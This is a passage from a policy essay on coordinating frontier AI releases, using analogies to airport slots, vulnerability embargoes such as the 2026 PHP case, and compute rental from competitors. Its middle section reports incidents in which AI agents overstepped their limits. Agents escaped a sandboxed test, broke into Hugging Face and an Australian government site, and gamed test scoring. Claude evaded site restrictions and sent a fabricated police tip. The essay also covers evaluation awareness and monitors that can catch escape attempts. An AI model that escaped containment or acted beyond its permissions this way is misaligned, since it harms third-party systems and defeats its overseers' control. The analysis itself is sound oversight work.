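Cancellations are a bigger problem. In Schummer and Vohra's example, an airline holds two empty slots, first and third in the queue, and has one flight further back. If it gives up both slots, the flight moves up to fifth place. If it hides the first vacancy behind a dummy flight, the trades happen in a different order and the flight moves up to fourth. The paper quotes a 1996 memo in which the Department of Transportation was already asking whether the system could detect an airline that "sits on a slot" and take the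 slot away. Kellogg Insight's *which plane lands last* plays down the danger, on the grounds that the FAA would probably punish an airline it caught and the gain would not be worth the trouble.

A later paper, *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems*, shows that any rescheduling rule that minimises delay leaves room for airlines to gain by misreporting arrival times, the cost of delay, or cancellations. A coordinator therefore has to choose between the shortest possible queue and the most honest reporting. For AI testing, honest reporting seems more important, since a slightly longer queue adds days while a false report can waste a whole slot.

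Compression also doesn't let an airline choose its trading partner. In another of Schummer and Vohra's examples, airlines A and B each hold an early empty slot, and each has a later flight that could use the other's. Compression gives A's slot to a third airline whose flight is next in line, and both A and B end up worse off than if they had swapped. Schummer and Vohra's own algorithm, TradeCycle, finds and carries out closed loops of swaps like this one, while still giving airlines no reason to lie about delays. It doesn't stop airlines from hiding empty slots either. In a queue of four developers, the coordinator could spot such a swap by eye, so Compression, the simpler rule, would probably be enough.

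### What could stand in for take-off clearance

Airlines have to follow the FAA's slots because a plane can't take off without clearance. An airline that dislikes the rule can't set up a landing schedule of its own.

A testing laboratory can enforce its slots by declining to test a model before its turn, although the developer can still go to another laboratory or release the model untested. A release window has no equivalent check, because the developer can put the model on its own servers, or post it for anyone to download, on any day without anyone's permission.

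A government is the obvious candidate to assign release windows and testing slots. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules modelled on the FAA's. Amodei runs Anthropic, which the rules would bind. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. The FAA both certifies that aircraft are safe and decides when each flight may land, but Amodei borrows only the certification role. Two models could both pass and still come out in the same week, and a government confined to those four risks, with safeguards against favouritism, would have weak grounds for telling one developer to wait.

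The testers themselves might do better by making each place in their queue conditional on keeping to the agreed release windows, so that a developer that broke its window would lose its next slot. In the earlier example, B gained $6 million by ignoring the rule, and a week's delay cost it $10 million. If losing the slot held up B's next model by ten days, B would lose about $14 million, which is enough to make it wait. This works only on developers that want the tests. Cloud companies could add pressure by refusing to host a model released out of turn, though several of them sell their own models and would be judging a competitor.

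### Disclosing software flaws without a gatekeeper

Computer security has long used coordinated disclosure to time releases among parties that nobody commands. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write a fix, and the two sides agree between themselves on a publication date. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that GitHub's private reporting form has no field for an embargo or disclosure date, so the maintainer and the reporter have to settle the timeline directly.

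A default outcome drives the negotiation. The researcher sets a deadline, customarily 90 days, and publishes the vulnerability when it expires, whether or not a fix exists. The maintainer knows that the researcher needs no authority to do this. The default produces fixes because publication hurts a maintainer who is slow to act, but it also hurts users, who had no part in the delay.

The arrangement becomes harder when many companies distribute the same software. All of them need the fix early to prepare updates for their customers, and all have to stay silent until an agreed time. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* describes the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels dating from 1999 that tell recipients with whom they may share information. It isn't legally binding, and Akamai, which sells security services, says it works because the participants want it to. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* explains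 that when one company releases a fix early, attackers can compare the repaired program with the old one, work out what changed, and use the flaw against customers whose suppliers are still waiting. Fastly competes with companies that moved early, but its technical point is valid.

Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers, strained this arrangement in 2017. Google's researchers told the chip makers in June, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, well beyond Google's usual 90 days. Fixing the flaws meant changing the Linux operating system, whose developers work in public. Outsiders noticed the unusual changes and guessed the reason, so the companies published on 3 January, six days early. Even so, the companies had kept a valuable secret for seven months despite being fierce competitors.

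### The PHP embargo of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the first signs of one serious flaw to 2024. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on which of several imperfect fixes to adopt, so the work stalled and restarted over months. The foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, calls this a structural failure, and the team is moving toward majority votes. A coordinator whose charter requires unanimity would risk the same delays.

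On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that the flaw let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause the same day. The maintainers planned to publish fixes for this flaw and a related one on 22 October at 14:00 UTC, 72 days later. Close to 100 vendors were keeping the embargo, according to Nils Adermann, a member of the foundation's board.

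The embargo began to fail on 20 October, when the flaws' catalogue numbers spread online. One person who posted them, a self-employed consultant, says in Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* that there was no embargo according to a contact, who had heard this from somebody else. Word of the restriction had been lost as the news passed from person to person. That evening the PHP project announced the coming release and brought it forward by a day. About half an hour later, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), Calif accidentally posted a video of its attack working. It took the video down, but copies were already circulating.

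At 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the new time, the software supplier Chainguard publicly released repaired versions. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) presents both sides. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, says that other vendors had confirmed attacks, that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case, and that Chainguard told the group at once. He also says Chainguard had found the flaw on its own in one night by giving an advanced AI model a basic prompt. Adermann replies that vendors had seen only probing, and that Chainguard acted alone without contacting the PHP team. Barnes sides with Adermann, because somebody is always probing and an embargo that ended on such evidence would never hold.

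Later evidence partly supports Lorenc. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reported that Amazon found someone had tried the attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October. So at least one outsider probably knew of the flaw during the embargo, though the attempt doesn't prove that the attack worked. Even so, the decision wasn't Chainguard's to make for a hundred others. The PHP team had reserved the right to publish early if it saw active exploitation, and Lorenc invoked much the same exception. They disagreed about whose evidence counted and who could end the embargo. An AI charter with a similar exception should name the person who decides whether it applies, require a decision within an hour or so, and have everyone release together if it does.

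The six hours may have mattered less than the argument over them suggests. About three weeks later there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. By 19 November suspected China-linked hackers had used the flaws to enter a network affiliated with the US government, and more than half of some 50 million exposed servers still lacked the fix (Cybernews, *PHP security Groundhog Day*, 2026), which even a perfectly kept embargo would not have installed.

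### Project Glasswing as a staged release

Anthropic's Project Glasswing applied the idea of an embargo to a tool that finds software flaws. In early April 2026, it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, so they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic widened the group in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*).

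Anthropic could enforce this stage alone because it decides who uses its model, but it could not decide how long the defenders' head start would last. OpenAI found the PHP flaw on the same day as Calif, which shows how quickly several parties with good models can find the same weakness. If another developer released an equally skilled model to everybody in May, the defenders' exclusive access would end then. Release windows would help because a developer with a similar model could wait until the defenders had finished, or give its model to defenders Anthropic had left out.

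CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 up to October. Anthropic or its partners rated more than 33,000 of the total high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, so the true total is probably much higher. It also reports that more than 9,300 patches had come out, equal to about 7% of the flaws counted.

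A separate count gives a worse result. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that it reports to outside maintainers, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reviewed it in November. Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings and had listed 7,349 of them. After removing duplicates and withdrawn reports, 5,276 remained, of which 217 (about 4%) were marked as fixed. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) had counted 202 fixes in September, so in two months the number of claimed findings rose by nearly 12,000 and the number of recorded fixes by 15. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without the ledger recording it. But volunteers have to check a stranger's report before they patch, whereas a company can patch its own code as soon as it has confirmed a flaw.

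Many of those reports are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, received 45 from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic said in October that it had reviewed by hand only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and lacked the people to check the rest. It has since offered maintainers a scanner that leaves the checking to them. PHP's security team has published 15 flaws since July while working through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

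The choice of partners also drew criticism. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* objects that members got exclusive access to a model far beyond anything on public sale, and it cites an argument that AI companies have a record of overstating security risks to justify such restrictions. Apart from any question of competition law, the weakness for coordination was that one company chose the members. In October Anthropic replaced the list with three tiers, each with its own entry requirements. Open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reported flaws can apply for the lowest tier. Anthropic and the US government together vet applicants for the highest, which covers systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Applicants now know what they have to show, but Anthropic still writes the rules and judges the applications, and a power company outside the United States may dislike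 having the US government check its credentials.

Maintainers could queue reports by combining the airport's rule with the publication deadline. Suppose cURL agrees to examine 20 reports a fortnight while four developers' models are scanning it. Each developer gets five places and fills them with its most serious findings. A developer with nothing to report gives up its places and receives later ones in return. Stenberg can enforce this without any authority over the developers by leaving a developer's sixth report unopened. The 90 days would run from the date a report takes one of these places, because a maintainer who receives 45 reports at once cannot meet 45 deadlines.

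The queue would need an exception for flaws that attackers are already using, and the PHP dispute shows how important it is who decides when that exception applies. Waiting is also risky. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) argues that fast AI scanning has already made the 90-day window pointless. Chainguard took one night to find what the PHP team had kept secret for more than two months, and an attacker with a similar model could likewise find any flaw still waiting in the queue.

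## Why learned models are harder to coordinate than aircraft or satellites

An air traffic controller knows a lot about a flight before it leaves. The aircraft's type gives its speed and range, the flight plan gives its route, and the call sign identifies the airline to phone if something goes wrong. Satellite operators know less about one another's plans, but they usually know who owns each satellite, and physics determines most of what it can do next.

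A developer's filing can't offer the same certainty. Companies train models on data rather than designing them part by part, so they learn what a model can do by testing it, and those abilities can change when someone gives the model new tools or instructions. In three incidents that came to light in 2026, a developer's agents acted on outside systems in ways nobody at the company had intended.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

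In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, puts the number of agents at about 1,200. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and looked for the answers. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers.

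Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its security team stopped it, and the company published an account on 16 July. By then it had also gone to law enforcement, without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's post, led OpenAI's staff to odd activity in their own network. They connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July they told Hugging Face and the public. Reuters' sources, cited in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, said OpenAI did not know about the intrusion until it saw Hugging Face's post.

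In late May, a team inside OpenAI had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about the messages.

No filing would have warned a coordinator of this, because OpenAI would honestly have described an internal test that touched no outside systems. The coordinator could have helped on 16 July by phoning the duty officer at each developer and asking whether any of its agents matched Hugging Face's description. OpenAI's tests were still running that day. It began stopping them on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters, so an earlier search might have spared OpenAI some trouble as well as answering Hugging Face's question.

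### An Australian health statistics site

OpenAI then searched billions of earlier training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. By 12 August it had found that on 18 June an unreleased model that it had asked about public spending on medicines had broken into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a site run by the government agency Services Australia. According to OpenAI's statement, summarised in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands, copied internal files and created new ones, but the company found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records. OpenAI's agents had also been active on three other Australian government sites, with less serious results.

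Australian systems hadn't detected the break-in, and Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that the authorities are investigating why. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the response through emails tabled in parliament. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

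The email also turned out to be wrong about credentials, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of the model accessing them, but its later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

A coordinator could not have helped during the weeks when nobody knew of the breach. It could have shortened the month that followed by holding OpenAI to a deadline for telling the agency, and the last few days by supplying the phone number of someone on duty.

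### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October Anthropic reported cases in which its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, several of them belonging to American government bodies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic considered the effects minimal.

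In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it sent the police a tip written as if by someone who remembered seeing a person matching the description, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic interprets the transcript as Claude making up example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the crime centre.

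Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police the following week, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The police called the delay unacceptable. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports that Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, and that the administration announced the same day that AI companies must tell affected parties about such incidents.

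A coordinator would have had little information to act on here. Anthropic couldn't have listed the police site in a filing, because the pages were random. Its instructions to Claude ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention forms, which are easy to overlook. A coordinator could respond to one company's omission with a rule for all of them, such as that test agents may read live websites but never write to them. Anthropic went further on its own and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

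The delays in the three cases had different causes, which are easier to see if we separate the time a developer took to find the problem from the time it took to tell the victim.

| | Hugging Face | Services Australia | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to notice | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| From the agents' act to the developer finding it | 9 days | Up to 8 weeks | About 10 weeks |
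| From finding it to telling the victim | 1 day | At least 4 weeks | About 1 week |

Hugging Face probably got its answer fastest because it had caught the intruders itself and complained in public. The other two victims didn't know there was anything to ask about.

### What the developer doesn't know when it files

OpenAI was running a test to learn what its models could do and what safeguards they needed when the agents broke into Hugging Face, so it had no reliable capability class to file beforehand. A developer could honestly enter "unknown" for any new model, and the coordinator could treat that as the highest class until results came in, but then every test of a new model would raise a warning.

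A rating for one agent can also understate what many agents can do together. Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that a group of agents may have abilities or goals that none of its members has. They distinguish collusion, in which agents cooperate when they shouldn't, from miscoordination, in which agents with a common goal get in each other's way. Both happened in July. OpenAI's agents divided up the work, passed on discoveries and pooled the computing power of runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. One group also blocked another group's queue at Hugging Face, and the second group complained on the message board that the first had ignored its requests to pause.

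The same model can also behave very differently in a different set-up. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the hacking test and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. The agents mainly responsible for the incident had also used an unusually large amount of computation to reason about each task. A filing that names only the model therefore omits much of what an outsider would want to know.

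Airlines rarely refit an aircraft, but a developer can rewrite a model's instructions in an afternoon, and no coordinator could read a new filing each time. The charter might require a filing only when a change removes a safeguard or gives the agents new access, such as the ability to use the internet or write to other people's systems. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to file in July, because it ran the test without the safeguards its public products have.

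Test results can also mislead because a model may recognise a test and act differently. If it behaves better, outside testers will rate it as safer than it is in use, and the coordinator will underestimate the load on defenders. OpenAI's agents paid attention to how the test would score them. Some had read the test's published paper and code, and they kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right answer because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this.

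Anthropic has found the opposite mistake. In incidents it disclosed in July and September, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Claude went on to attack real systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A coordinator should therefore ask for records of a model's behaviour in ordinary use as well as its test scores, though a new model may have none.

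### Who gets the warning, and when

Developers can coordinate by consulting each other only if people have time to talk. The agent that broke into the Medicare site did it between about four and five in the morning, Australian time, so even a duty officer who answered within the hour might have been too late. At Hugging Face, one agent held back, reasoning that it shouldn't harm outside systems, until another agent posted permission to go ahead with a six-minute deadline. Only limits agreed in advance, like a cap on requests, can work at this speed, and each developer has to build them into its own software.

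A warning also has to reach whoever operates the system. Aircraft broadcast their identity, but a request from an AI agent can look like a request from anyone. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages. At present, a victim's best way to find out whose agent was responsible may be to publicize the incident and wait for a developer to acknowledge it.

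In all three incidents the agents were the developer's own, and the developer held the records. Much ordinary deployment is harder to coordinate because customers run the agents. If a bank builds an agent on OpenAI's model, the bank chooses the instructions, tools and websites. OpenAI tells such customers in *Misalignment monitoring* that it can stop a conversation when it sees a possible problem, but that its monitoring misses some problems and flags some legitimate activity, so they should keep their own safeguards. The developer can therefore stop an agent without knowing its purpose, and the bank, which does know, has never dealt with the coordinator. The largest customers could register with the coordinator the systems their agents access, and developers could pass warnings on to the other customers.

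Outside partners may control part of a developer's own testing. An outside partner had built all the evaluations in which Claude unexpectedly reached the internet, so the developer would have needed that partner's help to make a useful filing.

### What a developer can do that an airline can't

In some respects, models should be easier to coordinate than aircraft. If a model is hosted, so that it runs only on machines the developer controls or rents, the developer can record everything the model does, slow it down, stop every copy at once or go back to an earlier version. An airline that loses confidence in a type of aircraft has to land each one safely before taking it out of service. A coordinator can therefore get a hosted model stopped with one call to its developer, without operational control.

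Developers have started to use these powers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that watches for a model trying to escape its testing environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Thirty minutes may be too slow to catch an agent working to a six-minute deadline, as one did at Hugging Face, but it is much faster than companies could arrange a meeting.

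The incidents weaken this argument, because the developers had the means of control but didn't use them in time. OpenAI says the monitoring it now runs on models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the company wasn't monitoring those tests. The transcript of Claude's false tip sat in Anthropic's records for ten weeks. Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done to someone else's server.

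### Identifiers, contacts, logs and a duty to warn

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues argue that agents need shared systems around them, as the web needed a standard for secure connections. Some would tie an agent's actions to a person or company, and others would help detect harm and undo it.

An agent identifier is a label that an agent shows to the sites it visits, linked to a record of who is responsible for the agent. It would probably have worked in Philadelphia, where Claude used an ordinary form normally and the site could have refused tips from labelled visitors. It would have been much less useful at Hugging Face, where the agents were working through other people's accounts. An agent can drop its label unless the developer's network adds it, and these agents had already got past the network controls. In Australia nobody was looking, so nobody would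 have read a label in the site's records.

Törnberg points out that operators can copy, replace or reconfigure agents, so accountability has to rest on an identifiable person or organisation. A label should therefore lead to a company's duty officer, since nobody can hold a deleted copy responsible. If websites block every labelled agent, honest companies lose access and others have an incentive to leave the label off. Sites could offset this by allowing labelled agents more requests per hour.

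A registry of responsible contacts would have helped most in Australia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the minister responsible admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. A stranger's email about a rogue AI agent must have looked like another hoax. With a registry, OpenAI could have phoned a named official, who could have checked that the call was genuine. But this would have saved only days of the 84-day delay. It is also not always obvious whom to list. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents in July also used a program that a customer had left unsecured on the cloud company Modal, while Modal's own infrastructure was unharmed. If the registry had listed only Modal, Modal would have had to supply the customer's details.

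The developers could find their agents' actions only because they had activity logs, so logs could shorten the longest delays in the table if someone reads them. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts. Anthropic began searching on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, found incidents going back to April and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. A coordinator could ask every developer to search its logs whenever one of them reports a new kind of failure.

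The coordinator shouldn't hold the logs, because they contain many of companies' and customers' secrets. Instead, it could pass a victim's question to a developer, such as whether any of the developer's agents visited a certain address on a certain night, and the developer would answer yes or no. The cryptographic matching that companies might use for their agents' targets would also work for large numbers of these questions. Logs would also help a developer correct its first account, as OpenAI had to do about the credentials.

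A duty to warn affected third parties deals with the time between finding a problem and telling them about it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared on 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, including those where the company may have to notify an outsider, although these are the cases where an outsider is most likely to need a deadline.

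A public report of an unrepaired flaw invites attackers, so it makes sense to delay publication, but there is much less reason to delay a private call to the owner of the damaged system. A charter could require that call within a day or two of a credible suspicion and let the developer correct the details later. A developer's lawyers may still prefer to wait until the investigation is complete, since an early admission could become evidence against the company.

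Australia is moving in the same direction. It plans a law that would make developers of the most advanced models report incidents to the government rapidly, but it has not yet defined an incident or set a deadline, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A parliamentary committee also recommended limits on how officials may use information that companies volunteer, and the government has agreed to explore something similar. Such limits would ease the lawyers' worry. But a report to the government warns a private victim such as Hugging Face only if an official passes it on, so the charter would need its own rule about telling the victim directly.

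### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone run the model on their own machines. After the July incident, OpenAI (2026) deactivated the unreleased model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. If the weights had been public, these steps would not have affected other people's copies. The developer of an open model can't recall it after a warning or stop other people's copies in a joint halt. The developer also has no logs of what those copies do, and a person who downloads the model to break into a hospital's computers won't give the model an identifier.

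Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to contain the intrusion and work out what had happened. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its July agents soon, so attackers and defenders will both have such models whatever the largest companies agree.

For a coordinator, this matters most in deciding what happens by default when two developers can't settle a clash. If a hosted release overwhelms defenders, the developer can restrict or withdraw the model. Nobody can do that once the weights are public, so the charter might let the hosted release proceed and make the open one wait. Developers of open models would reasonably object that this rule favours rivals who keep their models closed, and the charter could partly address that by capping the wait at a week or two.

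## Computing power rented from a competitor

A developer can have its own engineers stop a model it hosts. If the model runs on rented machines, their owner, who may sell a competing model, can stop it too. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is the best documented example, because both companies listed their shares in 2026 and had to describe the deal to investors. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had taken over xAI, the maker of the Grok models, that February.

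### What SpaceX rents to Anthropic and Google

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI built to train Grok. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of capacity. Two weeks later Anthropic said it would also use newer chips at Colossus 2, as HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) reported, although SpaceX was training Grok 5 there. By 3 June the agreements covered about 325,000 chips at the two sites, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

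Press reports of the price vary widely because they date from different months:

| Disclosed in 2026 | Monthly fee at full capacity | Largest possible total | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May, by SpaceX | $1.25 billion | Nearly $45 billion, to May 2029 | 90 days' notice |
| 3 June, by SpaceX | $1.25 billion | Unchanged | Three months, then 90 days' notice |
| 26 October, by Anthropic | About $3.1 billion | $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Fixed periods to January and March 2027, then 90 days' notice |

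The figures rose because the companies signed and amended further agreements between May and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), Reuters found in September an intermediate total of $84.5 billion in a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic expects to pay the full $3.1 billion a month only from December, when SpaceX is expected to have delivered all the chips.

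The $120.5 billion is a maximum. If one side gave notice as early as the agreements allow, they would end around late April and late June 2027. Anthropic's firm commitment from December onwards is therefore no more than about $22 billion, or seven months at the full rate.

Google signed a similar contract with SpaceX on 5 June. Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips from October 2026 to June 2029, and either side may end the contract on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. Verdict's *SpaceX signs $920m monthly cloud deal with Google ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that if SpaceX missed its 30 September delivery deadline by more than a month, Google could end the contract at once or keep the chips that had arrived for a lower fee. Google told reporters that it wanted "bridge capacity" to meet a surge in demand, according to Mint's *Elon Musk's SpaceX secures $920 million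 monthly Google deal* (2026). Google also rents out computing power to Anthropic, another rival.

### Contract terms and public statements

Musk has not always described the deal as the filings do. In late May he called it a "180-day lease" with 90 days' notice "thereafter", in a post quoted in Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). Read literally, that means at least nine months. SpaceX's June filing gives three months plus 90 days' notice, or six months in total. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reconciles the two by counting the notice as part of the 180 days. The filing is safer to rely on, because SpaceX is legally answerable to investors for it. The periods ending in January and March 2027 have since replaced both versions.

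Musk also wrote in May that SpaceX reserves the right to reclaim its compute if a customer's AI harms humanity. Willison (2026) comments in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic. SpaceX's description of the agreements to investors mentions no such right, but it is a summary, so the full contracts may contain one.

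| Subject | Documented in the filings | Only stated by Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the deal | Either side, on 90 days' notice after the fixed periods | SpaceX will provide "a reasonable off-ramp" |
| Reclaiming compute over harm | Nothing in SpaceX's description | SpaceX reserves the right |
| SpaceX's own needs | SpaceX can reassign the capacity to its own projects | SpaceX "might need it back at some point" |
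| Anthropic's future demand | Up to $120.5 billion | Probably another 10 gigawatts |

Once the fixed periods end, SpaceX can take its machines back on 90 days' notice without alleging harm. Ninety days would be too slow to stop a model that was doing damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so within days, so an effective safety right would have to work much faster and would need its own clause.

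### What an owner can do to its tenant

The most direct option for a competitor that rents out computing power is to withdraw it. Musk said SpaceX had asked for a short lease so that it could recover capacity if compute became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, said in May that Colossus would serve Claude's users, and a company cannot stop serving its customers for a few months while it looks for other chips.

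An owner can also favour its own training without breaking the contract. When chips fail, its technicians can repair its own cluster first. When a new building opens late, the owner can let the delay fall on the competitor's share. Anthropic warned investors that the big cloud companies might favour their own models in pricing or in access to compute, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Google's remedy for late delivery covers only part of this problem, since a slow repair is harder to prove than a missed date.

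Once the tenant depends on the machines, the owner can raise the price. In November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX could give notice when data centres become scarce, then offer Anthropic the contract again at two or three times the price (Teslarati's *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it*). The contract sets fees until 2029, but SpaceX can renegotiate them because it can end the contract on 90 days' notice.

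Even an owner that behaves well learns a lot about its tenant. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly steady rate for weeks, while the load from serving customers rises and falls with the working day. An owner watching the electricity meter can guess when a tenant's training run ended, and so roughly when to expect a release. A developer might give a neutral coordinator the same information in a filing, but here a competitor gets it, and no charter limits how the competitor uses it.

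If Anthropic uses Colossus mainly to serve customers, SpaceX learns less about the next Claude and more about Anthropic's sales. Under the agreements, Anthropic keeps its content, its models and the related data, but that probably doesn't cover SpaceX's own measurements of Anthropic's usage. SpaceX clearly values usage data, because it expects data from Cursor, a coding company that also buys computing power from it, to help train Grok.

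### The hold-up problem in small numbers

Economists call the price threat a hold-up problem. One company comes to depend on another, which then uses that dependence to demand better terms. How much it can demand depends on what it would cost the tenant to leave.

Suppose a tenant pays $100 million a month for chips that bring in $150 million, and could rent similar chips elsewhere for the same $100 million. Moving would take six months to arrange and cost $60 million, for rewriting software and running two sites side by side. The owner, which has to give only three months' notice, now says it will end the contract unless the tenant pays more for the following year.

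1. If the tenant leaves, it pays the $60 million moving cost.
2. Its new chips arrive three months after the old ones go. In each of those months it loses $50 million of profit, which is the $150 million of income less the rent it no longer pays. The gap costs $150 million.
3. Leaving therefore costs $210 million, or $17.5 million a month over the year. The tenant will accept any price up to $117.5 million a month.

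With six months' notice there would be no gap. Leaving would cost the tenant $60 million, and it would refuse to pay more than $105 million a month. Doubling the notice to six months cuts the largest price rise the tenant would accept from 17.5% to 5%.

The owner could double the rent, as in Palihapitiya's scenario, only if the tenant would lose $380 million for each month without chips, perhaps because its customers left and didn't come back. However, he was describing a shortage, when rents would rise everywhere. If similar chips cost $130 million a month elsewhere, an owner asking for $130 million is charging the market price, and only the rent above that comes from hold-up.

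The investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion for duplicate capacity, rebuilt systems and slower service. That is 20% to 33% of a year's fees at the rate then, $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic would otherwise stay for three years at the higher price, the figure falls to 7–11%. The fee has since more than doubled, so moving has probably become more expensive too.

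SpaceX also depends on the deal. An unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, according to International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Musk answered Palihapitiya that the clause "works both ways", because SpaceX would earn less if compute became cheap. While chips are scarce, SpaceX can find a new customer more easily than Anthropic can find 325,000 chips, but Anthropic would have the advantage in a glut.

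### Ways to protect the tenant

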